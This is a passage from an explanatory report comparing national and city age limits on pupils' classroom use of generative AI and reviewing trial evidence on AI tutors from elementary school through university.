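- **Upper secondary school**: students should learn to use AI appropriately, in preparation for further study and work.

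Norway's government asked its education directorate to issue national recommendations on AI, but English-language coverage made this sound like a law. Solsvik wrote that Norway was "imposing a near ban", and The Decoder's headline, *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*, omitted the "near". The government could have used the national curriculum, which is binding. On the same day, the directorate notified municipalities of a curriculum change on digital devices. From 1 August, schools must be especially cautious with these devices in grades 1–4 and must not let them dominate teaching, according to Utdanningsdirektoratet's *Læreplanendring om varsom bruk av digitale enheter på 1.-4. trinn* (2026).

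The advice had been getting firmer for two years. *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI*, Utdanningsdirektoratet's guidance from June 2024, included a section on shielding the youngest pupils but left school owners, mainly municipalities, to judge whether offering AI was appropriate. By April 2026 Nordtun, the minister, thought this was hard for municipalities to handle alone. Nordtun's letter to parliament expressed particular worry about children still learning to read, write and calculate, to concentrate, and to develop their own ideas. In May parliament voted unanimously for a proposal from the opposition Conservatives for clear, age-adapted guidelines.

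The government's other main reason was falling test scores. One in four Norwegian pupils reads below the level that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, considers the minimum for further education and work. Results from the OECD's 2025 PISA tests, published in September, again showed weaker reading among 15-year-olds. Bucher (2026) reported in *Pisa-nedturen* that teachers suggested screen use, less reading practice and the role of parents as explanations. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre dates the decline from around 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have started it. The scores are better evidence that Norwegian pupils need more practice than that AI has reduced the practice they get.

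Ola Svenneby, the Conservatives' deputy leader, called the announcement "surprisingly passive", while the head of the largest teachers' union considered it very intrusive to remove AI access for every primary pupil. Many schools also had to change existing habits, since 65% of primary-school leaders said in a national survey from autumn 2025 that their pupils used AI. Nordtun kept to the same approach in August, asking municipalities and schools to ban AI glasses in their own conduct rules, according to Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026).

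The middle tier is the most useful part of the policy for judging the American proposal. It bases when pupils start using AI on their teachers' readiness as well as their age, so a school with untrained staff should wait beyond eighth grade. It also gives pupils three years of cautious use before upper secondary school. The top tier, unlike New York City's plan, teaches students to use AI without requiring a trial stage first.

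### Lines drawn elsewhere

In November 2026, Denmark chose a slightly earlier start. Under its new national guidelines, pupils should not use generative AI before seventh grade, and then only where it helps them learn the subject. They should start learning about the technology in fourth grade. Like Norway's recommendations, the guidelines are not a ban, but they are stricter than Denmark's earlier recommendations. According to Eurydice, the European network on education systems, those were for schools to discuss with pupils when and how they could use generative AI in each subject.

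Florida came close to enacting Senate Bill 482. According to Rumberger's *Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, a law firm's summary, the bill would have stopped schools from giving pupils access to an "AI instructional tool" before sixth grade. The definition included machine learning, so the bill would have covered adaptive math programs as well as chatbots. But it made exceptions for English learners, pupils with disabilities, and any use that school staff directed and supervised. That last exception would have permitted most classroom use, so the ban would have applied mainly to young children using AI by themselves. In every grade, parents could have opted out, and instructional tools could not have simulated friendship or an emotional relationship. The rule against simulated relationships would have addressed the problem of children mistaking a chatbot for a friend without needing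 an age limit.

The Florida Senate passed the bill in March 2026 with at most two votes against, but it died in the House. Its failure is little evidence for or against sixth grade as a starting point, because House Speaker Daniel Perez had indicated that technology policy might be better left to the federal government, while Governor Ron DeSantis wanted the state to act.

| | Earliest general use by pupils | Conditions | Status |
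|---|---|---|---|
| Florida SB 482 | Grade 6, about age 11 | Earlier if staff direct and supervise it | Failed bill |
| Denmark | Grade 7, about age 13 | Only where it helps learning in the subject | National guidelines |
| Norway | Grade 8, about age 13 | Gradual use, after teachers have the skills | National recommendations |
| New York City | Grade 9, about age 14 | Supervised pilots and career courses | One-year policy |
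| New York bill | Grade 9, about age 14 | None | Pending bill |

Other governments have taken the opposite approach. The United Arab Emirates made AI a required subject from kindergarten, and Germany's education ministers called a ban "unrealistic and untenable", as The Decoder reported. But five-year-olds can study AI without using chatbots, since a teacher can explain what it is.

### Why ninth grade

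Mamdani defended the city's cutoff by comparing AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely but a 16-year-old is mature enough to learn to use. Most people would agree about those two ages, but the dispute is over the ages in between. Parents also don't usually keep children away from the stove until age 14. Many let a ten-year-old stir while they stand alongside, which is closer to Florida's exception for supervised use than to New York's rule.

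Mastery of basic skills isn't a clear reason to start in ninth grade either. Most children can read simple texts well before then, which would justify an earlier start in some subjects. But many pupils are still learning algebra and essay writing in high school. If one in four Norwegian pupils reads below the OECD's minimum, many teenagers would fail a readiness test based on reading.

The theory of practice and offloading better fits a different rule, one that lets pupils use AI for a task once they can do the task without it. A sixth grader who writes sound paragraphs could use a chatbot to criticize a draft, while a classmate who can't would keep practicing. But teachers would have to test every pupil in every skill, and the rule would publicly identify the slowest pupils. It would also make the children who might most need coaching tools wait longest to use them.

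A cutoff at ninth grade is much easier to administer because American pupils usually change schools then, and administrators can set filters and accounts by building. High-school students are also closer to college and work, which was Samuels's reason for treating them differently. Age 13 has some of the same practical advantages. Los Angeles used it in its former policy, Japan's 2023 guidelines call for special caution below it, and the main US law on children's online privacy stops applying at that age. Any age limit, including those for driving and voting, is somewhat arbitrary near the cutoff, and that alone is no reason to reject it. But the case for ninth grade over seventh or eighth is mainly administrative, and officials who present it as a finding about child development overstate the evidence.

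### Two pupils at the line

Ailish Brady, the New York City mayor's education adviser, explained in September that students can get an AI tool through a disability plan and that teachers can raise other assistive technology with their school's special-education coordinator. A fourth grader who reads like a first grader but has no diagnosis can't use either option, and the AI in the reading tutor Amira is turned off. Norway's exception is broader because it covers pupils who need AI-based tools "for various reasons". The Florida bill would have let any fourth grader use such a tutor if a teacher directed and supervised it.

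The argument for waiting is weakest for this child. An AI tutor that listens makes the pupil do the reading, so the objection about offloading barely applies. Software that reads a science text aloud does take over the reading, but it may be the only way for the child to keep up in science while learning to read. The tutor can still mishear a word and correct the child wrongly, and a weak reader may not notice. Lincoln Restler, a City Council member, also said that dozens of parents had complained about children talking to AI programs to learn to read. A skilled human tutor would be better if the school has one, but otherwise the child may get no individual help at all. In that case, a supervised exception based on reading level would serve this child better than one that requires a diagnosis.

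A pupil's reading, self-control and ability to spot a chatbot's errors hardly change over the summer between eighth and ninth grade. New York City's dividing line is tolerable largely because its rules don't change much at that point either. A new ninth grader must take the lessons about AI and may join a pilot for at most 45 minutes a week, with a teacher supervising. None of the five pilot programs is a chatbot.

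The state bill has no rules for high school, so over the same summer a pupil would go from almost no AI in class to anything the district allowed. The bill also goes by grade instead of age, so a 15-year-old repeating eighth grade would have to wait while a 13-year-old who had skipped a year would not. Lawmakers could soften the change by borrowing from Denmark and Norway, teaching younger pupils how AI works before they use it and requiring the first year of use to be gradual, with a trained teacher.

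## What trials with younger pupils have found

In March 2026, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, included only 20 papers with strong evidence on AI in schools. An update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, released on 10 November, raised the total to 52. They screened 868 new papers. Only 201 had a suitable research design, and 32 of those passed a check of their methods.

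Twenty-eight of the 32 new papers are about student-facing tools, and five of those 28 studies took place in American K-12 settings. One enrolled only high-school students, another analyzed the records of students from fifth grade to college, and the other three tested AI with pupils in grades 6 to 8. No student-facing study in either review concentrated on elementary school. Most of the new research took place in colleges. Its most common subjects were science and computing, whereas the argument for waiting is mostly about reading, writing and arithmetic.

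The November review covers papers published by the end of June. Since then, researchers have reported on a two-year trial in Tennessee middle schools and on a reading tool for children in kindergarten through second grade, so the evidence on younger pupils is somewhat better than the review's count suggests.

### When AI use helps and when it harms

Walker and colleagues distinguish between having AI produce work, such as an essay draft or homework answers, and using it for learning support, such as explanations, hints and feedback on an attempt. In several studies, students who had AI produce their work did worse afterward without it, or understood less of what they had handed in. Results for learning support were better but inconsistent. Some students learned more than a comparison group, while others learned no more than they would have from a textbook or ordinary practice software.

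Students also tended to enjoy AI tools and rate them as helpful even when they had learned nothing extra, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that a tool helps them learn.

Most of this research is on college students and older teenagers. Only one new study in the review both found harm from students' own use of AI and included pupils below ninth grade. It analyzed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an adaptive math program, and compared text problems, which students can easily paste into ChatGPT, with graph problems, which are harder to copy. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions that checked what they remembered, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of answering correctly would have about a 43% chance.

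Walker and colleagues report that the drop in study time appeared among the older students. The study is therefore poor evidence that ten-year-olds skip their practice, although fewer of them may have been using ChatGPT at the time. It also measured what students did unsupervised, which a ban on AI in class would do little to change.

### A reading platform that pupils rarely opened

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to use a tool or not, so the groups should be alike at the start. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two such trials of an AI reading platform, with 355 elementary pupils. In one district, pupils in grades 1 to 5 used it at five after-school sites. In the other, pupils in grades 1 to 3 used it during the school day at two schools. Pupils in both districts were supposed to get at least two 30-minute sessions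 a week, for 14 to 31 weeks.

All the children had the platform. The only thing assigned at random was whether a child worked alone or in a small group with a human tutor, who encouraged the pupils and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. In the second district, the tutors were middle-school students with good grades in English.

Among the children assigned to work alone, 39% in the first district and 47% in the second never used the platform. Average use in this group was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, while the company that supplied the platform said pupils needed at least 30 minutes a week to benefit academically. A human tutor raised use by one minute a week in the first district and by just over four in the second. The pupils with tutors read more stories, but their end-of-year reading scores were no better.

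These averages include the children who never logged in, because the researchers used an intention-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they did afterward. Among the children working alone, those who used the platform were already better readers and were less likely to receive special education. Counting only the users would have made the platform appear to produce good readers, when in fact good readers were more likely to use it. An intention-to-treat estimate also shows school boards what happens to a class when the school provides the tool.

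Low use makes a null result hard to interpret. If one pupil in ten uses a tutor properly and gains a great deal, the class average will barely rise. In the first district, the human tutors added about 22 minutes of platform time over the study, too little for any reading method to be expected to show results. The samples were also small, and in the second district the margin of error on reading scores included both a substantial loss and a modest gain.

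The two trials could not show whether AI reading software works, because the comparison group had it too. They do weaken the claim that making AI available is enough to give every child a personal tutor. They also weaken the argument that a ban would deprive struggling readers of help, since those children were the least likely to use the software when they had it.

### A tool that listens to children read

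Accelerate, a nonprofit that funds research on tutoring and classroom technology, paid for independent evaluations of AI products during the 2025–26 school year. The studies followed about 21,000 students in fourteen states. In *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), Accelerate promised to publish a summary of every study, including those with disappointing results. According to the University of Maryland, Accelerate's 2025 technology grants went to ten products, among them the writing program Quill and the math tutor Goblins.

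The evaluation most relevant to the youngest pupils came out on 24 November. It covers LitLab, a tool children use to record themselves reading stories that match their phonics lessons. AI scores their accuracy and speed, and the teacher sees the results on a dashboard. Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) describes a study of 410 pupils in kindergarten through second grade at nine Arkansas schools. Pupils who used LitLab from January to mid-April scored higher on the state literacy test than similar pupils in other classrooms.

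The effect size was 0.38 standard deviations (SD). An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. It allows comparisons between different tests. An effect of 0.1 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and an effect of 0.38 SD to about the 65th. Accelerate equates the LitLab gain with two to three months of extra reading growth.

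That is a very large effect for about 20 minutes a week, half the planned amount. The average effect of reading technology is about 0.16 SD, and the researchers wrote that their result "warrants scrutiny before it warrants confidence". They did not assign pupils at random. Eighteen teachers volunteered, families opted in, and the researchers then matched each LitLab pupil with a similar child elsewhere. But their only reading score from the fall labeled each child "ready" or "at risk", and two children with the same label can read at very different levels. Teachers who volunteer for a reading project may also be better at teaching reading.

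The researchers also changed their main outcome from scores on specific reading skills, which differ by grade, to the overall test score, so that they could combine the grades. All nine estimates on the original measures favored LitLab, but none was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. It is believable that LitLab helped, but the reported size of the effect is probably unreliable.

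Like Amira, LitLab has the child do the reading, so the worry about offloading barely applies. But a teacher still needs to interpret its scores. The scores differed from the average of two human raters by 6.7%, while the raters differed from each other by 3.1%, and a noisy room or a quiet voice could cause a low score.

### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the nonprofit Khan Academy, asks guiding questions and withholds the answers, as many defenders of AI in class recommend. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested it together with Khan Academy's online lessons and exercises in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. The pupils were in grades 6 to 8, below grade level in math, and already attending daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes.

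In each school, the researchers randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other math software without a conversational tutor.

Math scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations a year over the two years, though this average was only marginally significant. The first-year effect was close to zero. In the second year alone, scores rose by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

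These estimates include pupils who had left the remedial program, often because their math had improved. By the spring of 2026, about four in ten pupils in the grades assigned to Khanmigo were no longer attending. To estimate the effect on those who stayed, Oreopoulos and Low divided the second-year gain by the share of time pupils spent in the program, which gives about 0.14 SD. This calculation assumes that pupils stopped benefiting as soon as they left, so 0.14 is too high if some of the benefit lasted.

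The AI tutor probably contributed little to the improvement. Pupils assigned to the program averaged nearly 11 hours of Khan Academy practice in the second year, and each hour was associated with a gain of about 0.008 SD. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found gains of about 0.005 SD an hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used the site most efficiently. Practice alone could therefore explain the whole improvement. Among pupils in the program, those who mastered more skills improved more. After the researchers accounted for skills mastered, pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more.

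Pupils made little use of the tutor, Khanmigo. In the second year, 96% of them sent it at least one message, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. About 39% of the messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Others said "idk" or asked for jokes, raps and essays. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically on each exercise page, but pupils' use of it didn't detectably change.

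A pupil who types only an answer may not be lazy, since a question such as "What is six times eight?" needs only a number. But a pupil who is stuck and doesn't ask for help gets none from a tutor that responds only to requests. Even with a mandatory session, a free account and a teacher in the room, most struggling pupils in the trial didn't use Khanmigo well. The trial can't show how much a pupil would learn by using it well.

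Under New York City's moratorium, a school could switch off Khanmigo and keep the exercises. The Tennessee pupils would probably have lost very little if their schools had done this. New York's state bill would also ban the exercises, which seem to be the part of the program that worked.

### The same math program with and without AI

The Khanmigo trial changed the software, the practice and the tutor at once. To isolate the AI tutor's effect, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, returned to the Hamilton County middle schools with NUMI, a math program built for the purpose, which combines short videos, exercises and worked solutions. Nearly 7,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 used it for one class period in the spring of 2026. At login, each pupil was randomly assigned a version with or without an AI tutor beside the exercises. The requirement to get three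 answers in a row right before moving on was also assigned at random.

Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly and finished about one question fewer in the first exercise, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. On a short test about a week later, they did no better overall than pupils without AI. However, among pupils who had to get three questions in a row right, AI users scored about three percentage points higher on the test question that matched the first exercise they had practiced, though the difference was only marginally significant. Oreopoulos, an economist at the University of Toronto, told FutureEd that there were "at least some hints" of a benefit but declined to call AI a game changer.

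NUMI also shows why researchers want an unassisted test, one that students take without AI. During practice, the three-in-a-row rule by itself raised the share of pupils who reached three correct answers in a row by 29 percentage points, but a week later there was no clear improvement in what they knew. A company that reported only the practice data could have claimed success. The problem is more serious with AI, because the software may have helped produce a correct answer.

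A single class period is a weak test of any kind of teaching. A tutor that helps pupils recover from mistakes might help more over a year, or pupils might tire of it, as they seem to have with Khanmigo. Still, because the two groups had the same lesson and the same program, the result makes a large immediate benefit from the AI unlikely.

### Reading and writing in sixth grade

The other two American studies of pupils below ninth grade in the November review are more favorable. Both concern Coursemojo, which asks sixth graders questions about the texts in their English curriculum, helps them build an answer and comments on what they write. LXD Research compared pupils who used it with pupils who had ordinary English lessons. In the first study, of 2,045 pupils in 12 schools, Coursemojo users scored about eight points higher on Tennessee's state English test. In the second, of 2,771 pupils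 in 13 schools, they scored 10.5 points higher on the Texas reading test and were more likely to pass it.

Neither study assigned pupils at random, so schools or teachers who chose the program may have differed from those who didn't. The second study found no significant difference on MAP, a widely used test that the Tennessee researchers had used to measure math. A real improvement in reading should usually show up on more than one reading test, although the state test may have been closer to what Coursemojo teaches. In the first study, pupils who used the program more scored higher, but conscientious pupils would probably use it more and score higher even if it didn't help.

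These results deserve some weight because pupils use the tool in ordinary lessons and the samples are large. They are the main evidence against the view that AI can't help with writing before high school. A randomized trial that tested how well pupils write without AI would be much more convincing.

### Sierra Leone and Ghana

The largest gain in recent randomized trials with pupils of this age came from Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 48 grade 7 and 8 math classes at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, where 1,763 pupils took at least one of the tests. The researchers randomly assigned half of the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which asks questions and explains steps, in two of their four weekly math periods for eight weeks. The other classes continued with standard lessons.

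The teachers planned these lessons themselves. They introduced the topic, gave pupils starter questions to type, and led a discussion at the end. Pupils shared a device in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes, while the teacher walked around to help. Classes averaged about 15 hours of use, more than the researchers had asked for. Only 5% of the conversations were mainly attempts to get answers.

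Among the 1,423 pupils who took both the first and last tests, those in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49. Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is so high partly because pupils there usually progress slowly.

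Google and Fab AI calculated a larger effect of 0.38 SD for pupils who completed at least 12 hours, by attributing the whole gain to the 69% of pupils who reached that threshold. But a pupil who had ten hours of Gemini lessons probably learned something too, so the lower figure is safer.

Pupils who were already good at math gained the most. Assuming a linear relationship, a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while a pupil who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06 SD. The researchers suspect that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation limited some pupils' gains. A school that bought such a tool to help its weakest pupils catch up might therefore see them fall further behind their classmates.

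It is unclear how far the result applies to New York. Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, so the alternative to Gemini may have been weaker than a typical American math lesson. Each school also had a full-time monitor who charged the tablets and solved technical problems. Google and Fab AI's trial excluded children under 13, so it can't show how elementary pupils or many American seventh graders would do. It does show that teenagers younger than New York's cutoff can learn from a general chatbot when a teacher plans and leads the lesson, which is roughly what Norway allows from eighth grade.

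An earlier trial in Ghana found an even larger gain. It tested Rori, a math tutor that pupils used through WhatsApp. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary of the 2024 study by Henkel and colleagues, pupils at eleven schools who had two sessions a week gained about 0.36 SD. Rori is now mostly of historical interest because it taught by text message, largely through short prepared lessons and practice questions, while Gemini composes its explanations on the spot and can also handle images and speech. The result suggests that regular practice on a phone can help where schools offer too little of it, but it doesn't show how a current chatbot would affect an American class.

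### The mayor's claim about company research

In September, Mamdani said he had seen no benefit from AI below high school outside company-sponsored research. Whether that holds depends on who paid for each study, so the following table lists the funders as well as the results.

| Tool and source | Pupils | Compared with | Main result | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reading platform, Robinson and colleagues | Grades 1–5, 355 pupils | Same platform without a human tutor | No significant difference in reading | Accelerate, Smith Richardson Foundation, a Spencer fellowship |
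| LitLab, Accelerate | Grades K–2, 410 pupils | Matched pupils in other classes | 0.38 SD in reading, not randomized | Accelerate |
| Khanmigo, Oreopoulos and Low | Grades 6–8, about 2,700 pupils | Usual remedial math | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils, the poverty research center J-PAL |
| NUMI, Oreopoulos and colleagues | Grades 6–8, nearly 7,000 pupils | Same program without AI | No overall gain after a week | Same as for Khanmigo |
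| Coursemojo, Walker and colleagues | Grade 6, about 4,800 pupils in two studies | Usual English lessons | Higher state test scores, not randomized | Not listed in the review |
| Gemini, Google and Fab AI | Grades 7–8, 1,763 pupils | Usual math lessons | 0.258 SD in eight weeks | Google.org, Gates Foundation |

The statement was already wrong if read literally. Oreopoulos and Low had reported a gain in August, and no AI company paid for their trial, although Khan Academy supplied data and advice. But the AI tutor was only one part of the package they tested and seems to have contributed little to the gain, so the study supports Mamdani's critics less than its headline result suggests. The NUMI trial was also independent of industry and measured the AI's effect separately, but it found only a small benefit on one question.

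The claim became harder to defend in November, when Accelerate published the LitLab result. Accelerate doesn't sell the product, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. But the matching had weaknesses, so a cautious mayor could still decline to change a policy based on this result. A more accurate version of his claim is that none of the independent randomized trials above shows a clear learning gain from generative AI itself. That is still a good reason to ask for more evidence before buying a product for a whole city.

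Mamdani's argument also depends on what counts as AI. Oreopoulos and Low report that experiments with older math software, including adaptive programs, have generally found gains of 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. Supporters of the state bill define AI to include those programs, so they can't use his argument as easily.

Google sponsored the Sierra Leone trial, but the design guards against some of the usual problems with company research. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and assigned classes at random. They hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Google staff still led the project and wrote the report. The company has said it will publish results from several more countries, and including some failures would do more for its credibility than another success.

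Most companies have much less evidence. EdReports found third-party evidence that AI features improved results for only one of the ten vendors it surveyed, Apfel reports in *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works*. If a company has added a chatbot to its math program, an older study of the program is weak evidence for the current version.

### Harm, no benefit and missing evidence

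Both sides of the dispute tend to treat a lack of proof as proof of the opposite. A study that finds no significant gain may have ruled out a useful benefit, or it may have been too small or too short to detect one. NUMI comes closest to showing no benefit, at least for a single lesson with a middle-school math tutor. The elementary reading trials are far from showing this.

There is little direct evidence of harm below ninth grade. None of the studies in the table found that pupils who used a student-facing tool scored significantly lower than pupils who didn't, so a large short-term loss from supervised coaching tools is unlikely. This doesn't show that ordinary chatbots that give answers are safe, because the tools studied mostly asked questions, gave hints or listened. In a German trial, all 241 students in grades 7 to 9 used a chatbot, so the trial could compare different prompts but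 not AI with no AI. The best-known harm from a chatbot that gives answers was in the high-school math study, and none of the trials here tested whether a fourth grader would do as badly. Teacher-facing AI may also do harm. In a trial in Türkiye, students in grades 5 to 12 became less motivated after their teachers got a chatbot.

There is no good evidence either way on many of the questions parents ask. None of the trials here randomly assigned elementary pupils to either a student-facing AI tool or no AI. Walker and colleagues found that researchers still don't know whether learning gains last, whether AI widens the gap between stronger and weaker pupils, or how routine use for schoolwork affects children's social and emotional development. The LitLab study included pupils with disabilities and English learners, but too few to detect anything except a large difference between them and their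 classmates. New York City makes exceptions for these children, among others, so it is deciding which tools they need with almost no trial evidence about what works for them.

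## The argument for supervised use in high school

Supporters of testing AI in high schools argue that students can read, write and calculate by ninth grade, so AI no longer threatens these basic skills. They also say that students will soon encounter AI in college and at work, and that people learn to judge it by using it with guidance. In their view, a teacher in the room can see when AI does harm, and officials can stop a small test if it goes badly. At the September announcement, Mayor Mamdani said that teenagers live in an "AI-saturated world" and that it would be irresponsible not to prepare them for it, according to the NYC Mayor's Office.

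Much depends on what "supervised use" means in practice. In New York City it means very little AI.

### Five pilots and two lessons

The city approved five products for grades 9 to 12. The usage amounts below come from New York City Public Schools, and the last column shows what they add up to over a 36-week school year.

| Tool | What students do with it | Time per student | Hours in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
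| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence, in English | 15 minutes a week | 9 |
| Edia | Solve math problems with step-by-step coaching, in class only | 20 minutes a week | 12 |
| Brisk Teaching | Work through activities that the teacher builds around a text or video | 20–40 minutes a week | 12–24 |
| Playlab | Use apps made for one assignment and check the output for bias and faulty reasoning | 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term | At most 27 |
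| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design AI solutions to problems in their community | One class period a week for a semester | About 13 |

The New York City Mayor's Office caps the pilots at 50,000 students in general education classes and at five classes in any one high school. No student may join more than one. Fifty thousand is about 5% of the school system's students but roughly a sixth of its high-school students. The city may never reach that cap. With 30 students in a class, five classes make 150 students per school, so more than 330 schools would have to run all five. Any high school can apply. Gould reported that in the second week of September officials were still working out which schools would take part, so few classes can have had all 36 weeks.

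Even a full year of Quill comes to only nine hours. The Sierra Leone trial aimed for 12 hours in eight weeks, or 90 minutes a week, which is six times the weekly time on Quill. Khan Academy is a closer comparison for Edia. Oreopoulos and Low estimated that each hour of math practice on Khan Academy was associated with a gain of about 0.008 standard deviations. If that rate held for Edia, 12 hours would raise scores by about 0.1 standard deviations, which is a worthwhile gain but not one a teacher would notice by watching the class.

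Even small amounts of use may help. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of the math tutor Goblins with 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. The study can't show that Goblins caused the difference, because more motivated students may have done more problems. Half the students reached two problems a week, while only 6% used Goblins for the half hour a week that vendors more often recommend. It may therefore be more realistic for teachers to assign short sessions than to plan long ones that students skip.

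Every high-school student, in a pilot or not, must also complete two 45-minute AI literacy modules a year, or six hours over four years. The modules cover how AI works, bias, data privacy, AI's effect on careers, and when it is appropriate to use AI for school. Students in pilots or career programs take a longer course, and career programs may use any AI tools the trade requires, as long as a teacher supervises.

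Mamdani promised that none of the five programs was a chatbot. He plainly meant products like ChatGPT and Claude, which he named, and none of the pilots gives students a general-purpose product of that kind. But Gould reported that some of the tools include chatbots that help with reading, math and grammar, so parents who relied on the mayor's assurance could reasonably feel misled. For learning, how a chatbot responds when a student asks for the answer matters more than whether a program includes one.

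### What students with the basics still lose

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of that question, a randomized controlled trial with nearly 1,000 students in ninth, tenth and eleventh grade at a large high school in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025, but the experiment took place in the fall of 2023 and used OpenAI's GPT-4, a much weaker model than the ones students use now.

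About fifty classes had four 90-minute math sessions each, which together covered roughly 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved examples on the board. Students then practiced on problems their teachers had written. Finally, they closed their books and laptops and took an exam alone, and each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practiced.

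Only the practice period differed between classes. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had laptops with "GPT Base", a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, which had instructions to act as a tutor but nothing to stop it from giving answers. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model but had hidden instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Those instructions included the correct solution to each problem and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

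The scores below are percentages of the available points. They combine the control group's averages with the differences estimated in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot (GPT Base) | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor (GPT Tutor) | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss is about 0.2 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had worked from the textbook. The 0.4-point difference between those two groups is well within the margin of error.

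GPT-4 might have caused the loss by teaching students wrong methods, or students might have copied its answers and skipped the work. Wrong methods were a real possibility, because the plain chatbot got the problem right only 51% of the time when the researchers typed the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" So they checked whether students did especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. The chatbot's errors lowered practice scores sharply but affected exam scores much less. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch".

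That finding is a reason to take the experiment seriously even though the model is old. A current chatbot would get nearly all of these problems right, so a student who copied from it would get more correct answers and have less reason to stop and check them. Better models may well make better tutors, but students don't learn more by copying from them.

The Turkish students could read the problems and do the arithmetic, so they had the basic skills that the argument for high school assumes. But they were still learning the topics they practiced, as the control group's exam average of 32% shows. A student who has mastered long division can still skip the practice in a new subject. Basic skills do lower the stakes, because a tenth grader who relies on a chatbot risks a weak grasp of one topic, while a second grader risks not learning to read. That is a fair reason to test on older students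 first.

The math study covered one school, one subject and four sessions, with an exam straight after each practice period. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo et al., 2025) reports better results from a smaller trial, which replaced ordinary homework with interactive GPT-4 sessions for some students in four high-school classes learning English as a second language. Those students liked the sessions and learned at least as much as the others, and one group learned significantly more. These results are encouraging, but four classes are not much evidence on which to base a policy.

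### Older students still

If maturity were the main protection, university students should be safer than ninth graders. The University of Maryland had built an AI study assistant and was considering offering it to all 40,000 students, but the provost first asked Jing Liu, who directs an education research center there, to test it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which ran in fall 2025 with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates.

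The researchers paired instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly assigned half of them to add the assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected. Where instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant than without it. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 SD and only marginally significant. Students with access also participated 0.90 SD less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college.

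There is good reason to doubt these numbers. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, pointed out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so just once. If the entire effect came through the students who used it, the assistant would have had to lower each user's grade by about 2.5 SD to lower the average by 0.37 SD. A drop that large would move a middling student to the bottom 1% of the class. A few short conversations can't do that, so either the assistant's presence changed how courses ran for everyone, or the instructors in the two groups differed by chance in ways that affected grades. With 15 instructors in each group, chance is hard to rule out.

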